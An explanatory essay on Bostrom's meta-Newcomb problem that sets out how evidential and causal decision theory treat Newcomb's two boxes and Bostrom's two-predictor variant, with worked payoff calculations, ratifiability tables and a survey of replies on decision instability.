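# Bostrom's Meta-Newcomb Problem

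## Why do evidential and causal reasoning disagree about Newcomb's problem?

The meta-Newcomb problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know everything relevant to the outcome. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published it in 2001, in a two-page article in the journal *Analysis*. It adds a second predictor to Newcomb's problem, which philosophers have argued about in print since 1969. Few people have written about Bostrom's version at any length, but the literature on the original is enormous. Most of that literature concerns a dispute between two rules of choice, evidential decision theory and causal decision theory, and Bostrom's version makes sense only in light of this dispute.

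### The two boxes

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, thought up the puzzle. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), a mutual friend told the philosopher Robert Nozick about it at a cocktail party, which Nozick later called "the most consequential party I have attended". Nozick wrote about the puzzle in his dissertation and then in "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice" (1969), the article that made it famous.

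You have two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only box B (one-boxing) or take both boxes (two-boxing), and you keep whatever is inside. A predictor with an excellent record has already studied you and forecast your choice. It put the million in box B if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left box B empty if it predicted that you would take both. The contents will not change before you choose. You know all of this except what the predictor forecast.

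| | Predictor foresaw one box, so B holds $1,000,000 | Predictor foresaw two boxes, so B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The predictor need not be supernatural. Nozick, writing in 1974 as a guest in Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column (*Reflections on Newcomb's problem*), suggested a graduate student from another planet who measures people's brains to test a theory of human psychology. But the predictor must be good at identifying both one-boxers and two-boxers. If 99% of people take both boxes, a predictor could forecast "both" for everyone and be right 99% of the time, but that record would give you no reason to think that one-boxers are more likely to find a full box. So "99% reliable" here means that the predictor correctly forecasts the choices of 99% of the people who take one box and 99% of the people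 who take two.

### Two rules of choice

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule to choose the act that would be the best news, with outcomes weighted by their probability given the act. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed your beliefs about whatever the act cannot influence. Write K for a possible state of the world, A for an act, and u(K & A) for how much you value the result of doing A in that state. Each theory then scores an act by summing over the states:

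EDT: V(A) = Σ P(K | A) × u(K & A)

CDT: U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(K & A)

Gallow's review of *Newcomb's Problem*, edited by Arif Ahmed, sets the two formulas side by side. They differ only in the probability they use for the state K. EDT uses P(K | A), the probability of the state given that you do A, while CDT uses P(K), your probability for the state whatever you do.

The causal formula works only if the states are things you cannot influence. The philosopher David Lewis called such states dependency hypotheses. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, a dependency hypothesis is a full statement of how the outcomes you care about do and do not depend causally on what you do now. Two of these matter in Newcomb's problem. In one, box B is full, so taking it alone would get you $1,000,000 and taking both boxes would get you $1,001,000. In the other, box B is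 empty, so taking it alone would get you nothing and taking both would get you $1,000.

Now put in the numbers, treating each dollar as worth the same as the last. With a 99% reliable predictor, EDT gives:

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(two boxes) = 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

One-boxing has a much higher expected value than two-boxing. The two values become equal only if the predictor's reliability drops to 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. Many of the readers who wrote to Gardner had found that cutoff themselves and saw no further problem.

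For CDT, let q be your probability that the million is in box B. It can be any number you like:

U(one box) = q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $0 = $1,000,000q

U(two boxes) = q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = $1,000,000q + $1,000

Two-boxing is better by exactly $1,000, whatever q is. The predictor's record may well have influenced your value of q, but q cancels when you compare the two options.

### The dominance argument

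The causal case for two-boxing does not need the arithmetic. In decision theory one act *dominates* another if it has the better outcome in every state, and the argument from dominance runs like this:

1. When you choose, box B already holds the million or already holds nothing.
2. Your choice cannot affect which of these is true.
3. If box B holds the million, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more than taking box B alone.
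4. If box B is empty, taking both boxes again gets you $1,000 more.
5. If an act has the better outcome in every state, and you cannot affect which state obtains, you should do that act.
6. So you should take both boxes.

The dominance argument assumes that your choice cannot affect what is in the box. Without such an assumption, dominance reasoning can go badly wrong, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass the exam, and also if he is going to fail, so he should not study. He is mistaken because studying changes his chance of passing. In Newcomb's problem, as Nozick told it, the predictor has finished before you choose, so your choice cannot change what is in the box.

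Most one-boxers accept that, but they would restrict the principle in step 5 to cases where the act is no evidence about the state. Many of Gardner's correspondents argued this way, and they could point out that the dominance disappears if the states are labeled differently. If the states are "the forecast is right" and "the forecast is wrong", two-boxing pays $1,000 in the first and $1,001,000 in the second, while one-boxing pays $1,000,000 in the first and nothing in the second, so neither act is better in both. A causal theorist will answer that these are the wrong states to use, because once the contents of the box are settled, your choice affects whether the forecast turns out right.

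Nozick himself stated the one-boxers' restriction in 1969, then rejected it because of the following example. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills in early middle age and also inclines people towards scholarship, and the other did not. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he reasons that choosing academic life would be a sign that he has the gene, so he takes up baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The choice affects what the man should believe about who his father is, but not who his father is or which genes he inherited. Lewis made the same complaint about EDT in general, which he said recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news".

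The story is less decisive than it looks. Nozick admitted in a footnote that the man already knows which life he prefers, and that this preference should be as strong a sign of the gene as the choice itself. If so, choosing baseball gives him no further evidence about the gene, and EDT need not recommend it. Nozick also warned, in Gardner's column, that nobody can settle a hard case just by producing a similar easy one, since whatever makes the first case hard may also be a reason to decide it differently.

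### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers also argue, more bluntly, that they predictably leave with a million dollars while two-boxers leave with a thousand. Lewis, himself a two-boxer, reported this taunt in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), which uses its words as the title. He replied that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have the million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational."

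Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* considers two versions of the one-boxer's argument. In the first, rational people choose the option with the highest expected return, which is one-boxing. This begs the question, because "expected return" here means the quantity that EDT maximises, and causal theorists deny that this is the right quantity. The second version is better, and is an inference to the best explanation. People who follow EDT end up richer in Newcomb's problem than people who follow CDT, and one-boxers argue that the best explanation is that following EDT is rational.

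Wells replies with a case called Bluecomb. The boxes are the same, but an observer fills the opaque one if he judges that you have blue eyes. Suppose that blue-eyed people happen to take one box and green-eyed people happen to take two. The blue-eyed people get rich, even though they each pass up $1,000. Nobody would conclude that they choose well, since they got rich by having better boxes to choose from. Wells thinks that comparing people's winnings is no test of their decisions in Newcomb's problem either, because if the predictor works from a brain scan, people with one kind of brain get a full box and people with the other kind get an empty one.

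An evidentialist may object, drawing on a footnote in Wells, that I would be too quick to call Bluecomb and Newcomb's problem equivalent. People know the colour of their own eyes, so taking one box tells a green-eyed person nothing new, and EDT recommends two boxes in Bluecomb, just as CDT does. But in Newcomb's problem you do not know what the scan found, and your choice is your best evidence about it.

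Wells also tries to direct the taunt at EDT, using a case in which everyone has the same opportunities because a fair coin decides what is in the box. The box holds either a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. You may take it free or pay $3,000 for it, and paying is plainly foolish. A predictor has set a light according to the contents and its forecast of your choice. Whether the light is on or off, an EDT follower who sees it will find that paying $3,000 is better news than taking the box free. Foreseeing this, the follower will pay a $2,000 fee to avoid looking, and so loses $1,000 on average, while a CDT follower gains $1,000 on average. In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, disputes the example. He distinguishes four decision problems that it might describe, and argues that EDT's followers do at least as well as CDT's in all of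 them.

Lewis thought that the original taunt ended in a standoff because each side judges the winnings by a standard the other rejects, and his reason still seems right. A two-boxer can say that the predictor rewards irrational people. A one-boxer cannot describe the situation that way, because on the evidential view a choice is rational precisely because you expect it to go with a large enough reward.

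Causal and evidential theorists can agree that, if you could, you should train yourself to be a one-boxer before the predictor studies you, because the training would help cause the million to be there. They disagree about what to do once the predictor has filled the box or left it empty.

### What the answer might depend on

Philosophers remain split. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for its 2020 survey of the profession give 39.0% for two boxes, 31.2% for one box and 30.8% for some other answer, among 1,071 respondents who could endorse more than one. Another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer. Decision theorists favor two boxes much more strongly. A forum post, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, gives 73% for two boxes and 21% for one among 48 of them. The public may lean towards one box. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to Gardner, 89 were for one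 box and 37 for two, though people who write to magazines about puzzles are not a random sample.

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) attributes the long disagreement to the vagueness of the story. Neal finds that how the predictor makes its predictions matters a good deal.

A moderately good predictor would need no exotic technology. It could sort people into categories, find out how often people in each one take one box, and predict accordingly. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of the population belong to a group in which only 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. With some randomising, a predictor who knows these figures and your group can reach 77% accuracy for one-boxers and two-boxers alike. That is well above 50.05%, so EDT and CDT already recommend different choices.

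Evidential and causal reasoning stop disagreeing if you know enough about how the predictor makes its prediction. Suppose a philosophy student knows that the predictor asked only what she studies, and that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes. She can work out that box B is empty before she decides. Her choice gives her no further evidence about its contents, so she should take both boxes on either theory.

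Neal argues for taking both boxes when the conflict is real and the predictor is of this ordinary statistical kind. Neal hopes the concrete detail will make this obvious to everyone, but it probably won't, because a convinced one-boxer can accept the whole mechanism and still cite one-boxers' higher average winnings.

Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate your thoughts in detail. On a functionalist view of the mind, which takes consciousness to depend on how a system works and not on what it is made of, the simulation would be conscious and have the same experience as you. You could not tell whether you were the real person or the simulation that the predictor runs to decide how to fill the boxes. If you are the simulation, choosing one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If you care about the real person's winnings either way, even CDT favours one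 box once your probability of being the simulation passes about one in a thousand, because a small chance of causing a $1,000,000 gain then outweighs a near-certain loss of $1,000.

That result assumes functionalism and a simulated chooser who cares how much money someone else gets, but it requires no change to CDT. CDT's recommendation changes because you can no longer be sure that your choice has no effect on box B. Bostrom's second predictor creates the same uncertainty without simulating anyone.

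## What is Bostrom's puzzle, and what does each theory tell you to do?

In *The Meta-Newcomb Problem*, Bostrom (2001) keeps Newcomb's boxes, sums of money and choice between box B alone and both boxes. A being named Predictor, who has an excellent record of predicting your choices, decides what goes into box B, but you do not know when. If he moves early, he has already predicted your choice and put the million in box B if and only if he predicted that you would take only that box. If he moves late, he watches you choose and then puts the million in box B if and only if you take only that box. In cases like yours, he moves early roughly half of the time.

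There is also a Metapredictor, who has an excellent record of predicting both your choices and Predictor's. Before you choose, he tells you that one of these is true:

- you take both boxes, and Predictor moves late; or
- you take only box B, and Predictor has already moved.

He does not tell you which, since that would give away your own choice. What do you do?

### Bostrom's reasoning

A "naïve non-causal decision theorist", as Bostrom calls her, finds this easy. She takes box B and leaves with a million dollars.

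A causal decision theorist has more trouble. In Newcomb's problem she knew that her choice had no effect on box B, but here she doesn't know that. If she is inclined to take both boxes, the announcement implies that Predictor will move after she chooses and leave box B empty because of her choice, so she ought to take box B alone. But if she settles on box B alone, Predictor has already moved and she can't change what is in it, so she may as well take the $1,000 in box A too. This leads her back to taking both boxes, "and so on ad infinitum".

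The article ends there. Bostrom offers no solution and does not mention AI. He writes only that causal theorists "seem to be in for a hard time", which is a weaker claim than saying their theory is wrong. He does not calculate anything, but his set-up includes all but one of the numbers needed to apply the two theories. The missing number is Predictor's reliability when he moves early, which we can again assume is 99%.

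### The payoffs

CDT compares your options under each dependency hypothesis. Three of these matter in Bostrom's puzzle, one more than in Newcomb's problem, because Predictor may not act until after you choose.

| | Take box B only | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor is late | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Predictor was early, and box B is full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Predictor was early, and box B is empty | $0 | $1,000 |

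If Predictor was early, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more, whatever he put in box B. If he is late, taking box B alone gets you $999,000 more. Neither act dominates the other, so the causal theorist can't use dominance to justify taking both boxes, as she did in Newcomb's problem.

A causal theorist can't bring dominance back by using just two states, "box B ends up full" and "box B ends up empty", even though taking both boxes is $1,000 better in each. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, restrict causal dominance to states that you know you cannot influence, and a late Predictor will fill box B or leave it empty depending on what you do.

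If Metapredictor's announcement is true, only three of the table's six outcomes can happen. Either you take both boxes before Predictor moves and get $1,000, or you take box B alone after he has moved and get either $1,000,000 or nothing. EDT uses only these three outcomes. CDT uses all six, because causal theorists think you should also count what your other option would have got you. Suppose you take both boxes, and Predictor sees this and leaves box B empty. If you had taken box B alone, he would have put the million in it, and Metapredictor would have been wrong.

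### The evidential calculation

If the announcement is certain to be true, taking only box B means that Predictor moved before you chose, and there is a 99% chance that he foresaw your choice. Taking both boxes means that he moves after you choose and leaves box B empty.

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(two boxes) = 1 × $1,000 = $1,000

Two-boxing was worth $11,000 in Newcomb's problem because the predictor had a 1% chance of mistakenly leaving a two-boxer the million. A late Predictor watches you choose and makes no such mistake. Predictor also needs much less skill here for EDT to favour one box. In Newcomb's problem the predictor must be more than 50.05% reliable, whereas an early Predictor needs only a greater than 0.1% chance of recognising a one-boxer.

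EDT's recommendation to one-box doesn't depend on trusting Metapredictor either. If you ignored him and thought Predictor was equally likely to move before or after your choice, whatever you chose, EDT would value one-boxing at $995,000 and two-boxing at $6,000.

### The causal calculation

CDT weights the three hypotheses by your credences, or degrees of belief, at the time you choose. Let q now stand for your credence that Predictor moves late, and f for your credence that he moved early and filled box B:

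U(one box) = q × $1,000,000 + f × $1,000,000 + (1 − q − f) × $0

U(two boxes) = q × $1,000 + f × $1,001,000 + (1 − q − f) × $1,000

U(one box) − U(two boxes) = $1,000,000q − $1,000

Since f cancels, CDT's recommendation depends only on Predictor's timing, not on how well he forecasts. CDT recommends one-boxing if q exceeds 0.001, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a million dollars to appear is worth exactly the $1,000 you give up.

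Before Metapredictor speaks, q is one half, and one-boxing leads by $499,000. A follower of CDT who faced Predictor alone, with no idea whether he had moved, would take one box without hesitation. All the trouble comes from the announcement, and to see how, write q as an average over the two things you might do:

q = P(late | both boxes) × P(both boxes) + P(late | one box) × P(one box)

If you fully trust the announcement, P(late | both boxes) is 1 and P(late | one box) is 0, so q equals your credence that you will take both boxes. The announcement need not change that credence. If early and late were equally likely beforehand whatever you chose, you learn which timing goes with each choice but nothing about which choice you will make. From then on, though, any change in your credence that you will take both boxes changes q by the same amount.

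| Your credence that you will take both boxes | Which option CDT favours |
|---|---|
| 100% | One box, by $999,000 |
| 50% | One box, by $499,000 |
| 1% | One box, by $9,000 |
| 0.1% | Neither |
| 0% | Two boxes, by $1,000 |

Suppose your credence that you will take both boxes starts at 50%. One-boxing looks far better, so you lean towards it and that credence falls. One-boxing keeps looking better until the credence drops below 0.1%. By then you are so sure that Predictor has already moved that you would rather take both boxes for the extra $1,000. As you lean back towards both boxes, your credence rises above 0.1%, and one-boxing looks better again.

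The loop is real but lopsided. Two-boxing looks better only when you are almost certain you will not do it, and never by more than $1,000. Bostrom's version doesn't show this because in it you go from one firm decision to the opposite one.

*Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt, 2019) explains why a causal theorist should not do the calculation once, at 50%, and stick to the result. A rational choice should rest on all the relevant beliefs you have when you make it. When you reach for box B alone, you believe that Predictor has already moved, and that belief is relevant. The paper traces the same kind of loop in an older puzzle about a man who hopes to avoid an appointment with Death. Armendt points out that the man need not go round forever. If he revises his beliefs continuously, he settles where his options tie, but if he revises them in jumps, he may well swing back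 and forth. In Bostrom's puzzle, the options tie at 0.1%.

### No option survives being chosen

An option is *ratifiable* if it still has the highest causal expected value once you are sure you will take it. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, describes this as "optimal if chosen". The paper's exact definition uses U(Y | X), the causal expected value of act Y after you learn that you will do X. An act X is ratifiable if and only if U(X | X) is at least as great as U(Y | X) for every alternative Y.

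The idea came from Richard Jeffrey, an evidential theorist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he used it to make EDT agree with CDT in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing is the only ratifiable option. Once you are sure that you will take both boxes there, both are worth $11,000 and box B alone is worth $10,000, so you have no reason to reconsider. In Bostrom's puzzle you always do:

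| | Causal expected value of box B only | Causal expected value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Once you are sure you will take box B only | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Once you are sure you will take both boxes | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

A problem like this, in which no option is ratifiable, is an *unstable decision problem*. CDT's advice changes as you make up your mind.

In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow calls a choice between two options "self-frustrating" if you know that, whichever one you choose, the other would make things better. If the announcement is certain, Bostrom's puzzle fits this description exactly. A one-boxer knows before she opens box B that she has passed up $1,000, and a two-boxer knows she has cost herself $999,000.

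Bostrom's problem is unstable because it pairs each act with the timing that makes that act a mistake, not simply because it has a second predictor. Suppose Metapredictor had instead told you that either you will take both boxes and Predictor has already moved, or you will take only box B and Predictor will move after you choose. One-boxing would then look better by $999,000 if you were sure you would one-box, and two-boxing would look better by $1,000 if you were sure you would two-box. Both options would be ratifiable, and Gallow would call the decision "self-reinforcing".

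None of this happens to a follower of EDT. EDT's verdicts depend on how likely each state is given each act, and those probabilities stay the same while you make up your mind. As Gallow explains, the verdicts do not depend on how likely you think you are to choose each option.

Some philosophers defend EDT by arguing that it recommends two boxes in Newcomb's problem. They say a self-aware agent notices her own inclination, or "tickle", before she acts. She can already infer from it what the predictor probably foresaw, so her choice gives her no further evidence. If this defence made EDT agree with CDT everywhere, EDT would have no stable advice in Bostrom's puzzle either. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, extends a recent version of the defence to unstable problems and proves that it gives no resolute answer on one plausible account of what the tickle is.

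In Bostrom's puzzle, though, a tickle should make no difference to what EDT recommends. Suppose you feel a strong pull towards both boxes, and conclude that an early Predictor would have had only a 1% chance of filling box B. Under EDT, taking box B alone is then worth $10,000, and taking both is still worth only $1,000. Metapredictor has told you how Predictor's timing correlates with your choice, and if you are certain that he is right, noticing an inclination in yourself can't weaken that correlation.

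### How far must you trust Metapredictor?

The loop depends on how literally you take the announcement. Bostrom writes that Metapredictor "informs you", and strictly speaking nobody can inform you of something false. But your reason for believing Metapredictor is his "excellent track record", which need not be perfect.

Very little doubt is enough to break the loop. Let e be your credence that Predictor is still to move, given that you take only box B. Once you are sure that you will one-box, q equals e, so one-boxing leads by $1,000,000e − $1,000. One-boxing is therefore ratifiable if e is more than 0.1%. If e is 1%, one-boxing leads by $9,000 when you are certain that you will do it, and by more when you are less certain. A follower of CDT can then take only box B, as a follower of EDT would, and still prefer that choice after settling on it.

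You can't infer e from Metapredictor's overall record. Suppose 1,000 people hear the announcement, and 990 take both boxes while ten take one. If Metapredictor is wrong about only one person, he has been right 99.9% of the time. But if that person is a one-boxer, Predictor was still waiting for one of the ten one-boxers to choose, so e should be about 10%.

Bostrom's loop therefore needs a much better forecaster than Newcomb's problem does. Metapredictor must be wrong about fewer than one in a thousand of the one-boxers who hear him. You might well have that much doubt that you heard him correctly or that he is honest.

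Whether this gives the causal theorist a way out depends on the amounts of money. The threshold for q is the amount in box A divided by $1,000,000. With $100,000 in box A, the threshold rises to 10%, and a 1% doubt about the announcement is no longer enough to stop the loop. If you are sure that you will take one box, taking both now looks better by $90,000. If you are sure that you will take both, with the same 1% doubt, taking box B alone looks better by $890,000.

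If box A holds $500,000, the threshold is one half, so Metapredictor need only be slightly more accurate than a coin toss, for both one-boxers and two-boxers. EDT still favours taking one box by a wide margin. A causal theorist can escape Bostrom's original puzzle by doubting Metapredictor a little, but she needs a different answer to this version.

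## Does the puzzle refute causal decision theory?

Bostrom never said that the puzzle refutes causal decision theory (CDT), and nobody seems to have published a direct reply to him. PhilArchive's *Citations of* page for his article lists four works, none of them mainly about the puzzle. In *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, Spencer (2019) groups it with other unstable problems that challenge CDT. Spencer and Wells say in a footnote that it helped inspire a case of their own. Kenny Easwaran cites it in a classification of Newcomb problems, and Briggs (2010) cites it in *Decision-theoretic paradoxes as voting paradoxes*, which criticizes both CDT and evidential decision theory.

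Briggs treats a decision rule as a voting rule, with your possible future selves as the voters. In Bostrom's puzzle, the voters are the self who has taken box B and the self who has taken both boxes, and each would vote for what the other did. Briggs proves that no rule can meet two requirements that seem reasonable for such elections. If that is right, a counterexample to CDT isn't enough reason to switch to EDT, which will have counterexamples too. Spencer rejects both requirements.

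Critics make two complaints about CDT in unstable problems. One is that its advice keeps changing, and the other is that it gives bad advice whatever you believe about your own choice. Bostrom's puzzle supports only the first.

### Death in Damascus and its relatives

The classic unstable problem is Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in 1978. As Armendt retells it, Death meets a man in Damascus and says he will come for him the next day. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him, because Aleppo was the city in Death's appointment book. Suppose the man knows that Death wrote the book weeks ago from reliable predictions, and that he will die only if he is in the city it names. Once he is sure which of the two cities he will be in, the other looks safer.

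In Death in Damascus, the man dies if he makes either mistake, so neither city is obviously the right choice. In Bostrom's puzzle the mistakes are very unequal, since a mistaken two-boxer loses $999,000 and a mistaken one-boxer loses only $1,000. Spencer takes one-boxing to be the correct choice, and it is hard to disagree. But CDT also favours one-boxing until you are almost certain that you will one-box, so a causal theorist who stopped deliberating at almost any point would one-box, as the critics want.

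CDT does worse in the Psychopath Button, a case by the philosopher Andy Egan. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live among them than die, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. If Paul starts out confident that he won't press it and isn't a psychopath, CDT implies that he should press it, but most people think he shouldn't.

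In Arif Ahmed's Dicing with Death, the man in Damascus can also pay a small fee to let a coin choose his city, and Death cannot predict the coin. Paying gives him an even chance of survival, while choosing for himself means almost certain death. Under CDT, he still shouldn't pay, because whatever he believes about the appointment book, CDT's calculation gives him an even chance or better in at least one city, and he can go there for free.

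### The Frustrater

Spencer and Wells's case, the Frustrater, has the same structure with easier numbers. You may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor who wants to frustrate you has divided $100 between the boxes based on a forecast of your choice.

| The predictor foresaw | Box A holds | Box B holds | The envelope holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | $0 | $100 | $40 |
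| Box B | $100 | $0 | $40 |
| The envelope | $50 | $50 | $40 |

The boxes hold $100 between them in every row, so their causal expected values always add up to $100. At least one box is therefore worth $50 or more, so CDT never recommends the envelope. Yet people who take a box nearly always find it empty. Spencer and Wells say that you are rationally required to take the envelope, as EDT recommends.

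They also give an everyday version in which a commuter can take one of two highways or a ferry. One highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is far slower, but she doesn't know which is which today. If she thinks other commuters reason as she does, she should expect whichever highway she picks to be the jammed one.

Spencer and Wells are two-boxers, so they need to explain why the taunt "Why ain'cha rich?" should count here and not in Newcomb's problem. They use a variant, the Semi-Frustrater, in which you point to one of two boxes with either hand. A predictor has put $100 in the box it expects you not to choose. Pointing with your right hand earns an extra $5, but the predictor is right about 90% of right-handed choices and only half of left-handed ones. Right-handers therefore average $15 and left-handers $50. Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem can blame their lower winnings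 on worse opportunities, but right-handers can't, because everyone chooses in a room containing $105.

Two-boxers can't use this excuse in Bostrom's puzzle either. If the announcement is true, Predictor was still waiting when they chose, and they could have had $1,000,000 by taking box B alone. One-boxers could have averaged at most $991,000, by taking both boxes, because an early Predictor leaves box B empty for 1% of them. Two-boxers therefore have slightly better opportunities than one-boxers but get only $1,000. This is a strong argument against taking both boxes, but it is an argument against CDT only if CDT implies that you should take them.

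Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, thinks the Frustrater is no new threat to CDT. The envelope is a sure $40, and preferring it to a gamble that looks better on average is ordinary risk aversion. Causal theorists already have to accommodate risk aversion or explain it away, and can do the same here. A critic could answer that once you know which box you are taking, you expect it to be empty, so you are hardly gambling. Solomon's diagnosis also doesn't fit Bostrom's puzzle. Taking both boxes guarantees at least $1,000, while taking box B alone might get you nothing, so a preference for safety would favour the wrong option.

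### Letting your beliefs settle

One defence of CDT is that its critics ask for a verdict too early. Joyce (2011), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, compares them to a blackjack player who bets without looking at her second card, though looking is free. In an unstable problem, noticing which act you favour is like looking at the card, because it gives you evidence about what your acts would cause. You should take that evidence into account before acting.

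Joyce works through another of Egan's cases, in which you have a gun aimed at a despot. A fifth of the population have a brain lesion that makes people more willing to shoot but certain to miss. Killing him is worth 10 to you, missing is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. If you think you have a 20% chance of having the lesion, shooting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so you lean towards it. But leaning towards it is evidence that you have the lesion, so your credence that you have it rises. Once it reaches 25%, shooting is worth 0, the same as not shooting, and you have no reason to lean either way.

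Joyce uses Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation. You calculate the causal expected value of each option, become more confident that you will take the options that look better than your present prospects, and repeat until the values stop changing. In Bostrom's puzzle that happens at the 0.1% tie, where each option is worth $990,010.

On Joyce's theory, you may take either option at this point, or let a lottery with any odds decide. So a follower of CDT may take both boxes, provided she was 99.9% sure she wouldn't. As soon as she decides to, she will know she has given up $999,000. Joyce accepts that you can rationally do something you know you will regret. He thinks rationality requires only that you maximise causal expected value given everything you could have known before deciding. He gives little weight to contrary intuitions, since psychologists have found that people make systematic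 mistakes about choices and keep making them even after reflection.

Armendt also defends CDT against Egan with a simpler argument. CDT endorses shooting when Mary, the would-be assassin in Egan's original story, first considers it, but endorses not shooting once she comes to expect that she would miss. Egan sees a mistake because he applies the first endorsement after her beliefs have changed.

These replies are good in Egan's cases, where CDT doesn't require the act that seems wrong. They are less satisfying in Bostrom's, because Joyce's theory permits two-boxing, which is much worse. They don't help with the Frustrater, since no settled state of belief makes the envelope look best.

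### Requiring a choice you can stand by

Another response is to make ratifiability part of the theory. The strict version forbids any option that isn't ratifiable, so it forbids every option in Bostrom's puzzle. Lexical ratificationism instead ranks ratifiable options above all others, and one version uses evidential expected value to choose among options of equal rank. This version recommends two boxes in Newcomb's problem, where that is the only ratifiable option. No option is ratifiable in Bostrom's puzzle or the Frustrater, so it agrees with EDT and recommends one box in the first and the envelope in the second.

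That is a good set of answers for anyone who wants to be a two-boxer without getting caught in Bostrom's loop. But Spencer, like Spencer and Wells, rejects the theory because of Three Shells, a case adapted from Skyrms. You choose one of three shells, and a reliable predictor has filled them like this:

| The predictor foresaw | Shell A holds | Shell B holds | Shell C holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell A | $5 | $0 | $0 |
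| Shell B | $0 | $9 | $10 |
| Shell C | $0 | $10 | $9 |

Only shell A is ratifiable, because if you are sure you will take B, you would rather have C, and vice versa. So under lexical ratificationism, you should take A and its $5, even if you are confident that you won't take it and that the other shells hold $9 and $10. Spencer thinks you should take A only if you were already confident that you would.

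The same objection to lexical ratificationism arises if we add an option to Bostrom's puzzle. Suppose you could also walk away with $1,500, and Metapredictor's announcement included a third possibility, in which you walk away and Predictor has already left box B empty. Walking away would be ratifiable, because if you were sure to do it, you would expect only $1,000 from taking both boxes and nothing from taking only box B. The other two options would still be unratifiable. Under lexical ratificationism, you should then take the $1,500 and pass up an option with an evidential expected value of $990,000. It seems absurd that adding such a poor option should change the answer.

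### When causal value cannot guide you

Spencer explains where CDT goes wrong differently. A reason for choosing an option must still hold once you choose it. If you take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, you can know that you will take them and also that doing so has the highest causal expected value. In an unstable problem, you can't know both of these things about any option. Spencer and Wells say that you then lack "stable access" to causal expected value, so it can't be what makes your choice rational.

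Spencer concludes that no single quantity determines the rational choice in every problem, a view he calls rational pluralism. He thinks you should maximise causal expected value in stable problems, so he is a two-boxer, but use a different quantity in unstable ones. The simplest candidate is EDT's expected value, which gives the verdicts he wants in Bostrom's puzzle, the Psychopath Button and Dicing with Death.

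He goes further because of the Meta-Frustrater, a case with two levels of prediction, like Bostrom's. You again point to a box with your left or right hand, and you again earn an extra $5 for using your right hand. Two minions try to frustrate you. One is right 90% of the time, whichever hand you use, and the other is right half of the time. The Meta-Frustrater has already predicted which hand you will use. It has assigned you the better minion if it predicted your right hand and the worse one if it predicted your left.

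EDT favours the left hand, by $50 to $15, because using it is a sign that you have the worse minion. But whichever minion you have, you would expect $5 more from using your right hand. Spencer thinks that you should use your right hand, and that people who use their left are managing the news, as one-boxers do in Newcomb's problem.

Spencer's final theory is meant to allow for this. CDT holds fixed everything you can't influence, including the past up to the moment of choice, and EDT holds nothing fixed. There is a series of quantities between these two, each holding fixed less of the past than the one before. On his theory, you should use the first one that gives a stable recommendation. In the Meta-Frustrater, that quantity holds fixed which minion you have but not what the minion predicted, and it favours the right hand. In Bostrom's puzzle, the theory recommends taking one box.

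The theory is ingenious, but Spencer calls it speculative. Oddly, it would recommend the left hand if the minions made their predictions before the Meta-Frustrater did, and Spencer is unsure whether that is wrong. To support the order of the series, he ran 15,000 simulated decisions and found that the quantities closer to CDT's scored better. But he scored each quantity by the causal expected value of the options it recommended, and an evidential theorist has no reason to accept that measure.

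### Evidence about your own choice

All this assumes that you can have a credence about what you are going to do. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi deny that you can while you are still deciding. Spencer and Wells agree with Joyce, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek that you can. If Spohn and Levi are right, you have no shifting credence to produce the loop.

This would probably not save CDT in Bostrom's puzzle. Once you fully trust the announcement, you are certain that Predictor moves late if and only if you take both boxes. So if you can't have a credence about which boxes you will take, you can't have one about when Predictor moves. But CDT needs that second credence to compare the options, because neither option dominates. Without it, CDT would escape the loop but give you no advice.

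CDT does not allow a causal theorist to ignore the announcement just because it is partly about her own future choice. Joyce points out that CDT requires you to attend to any evidence about what your acts would cause, including evidence about what you are likely to do. Here, Predictor's timing determines whether your choice can put a million dollars in box B. A causal theorist can also accept foreknowledge as evidence. If you had good reason to trust a crystal ball that showed a fair coin landing heads, you should bet on heads.

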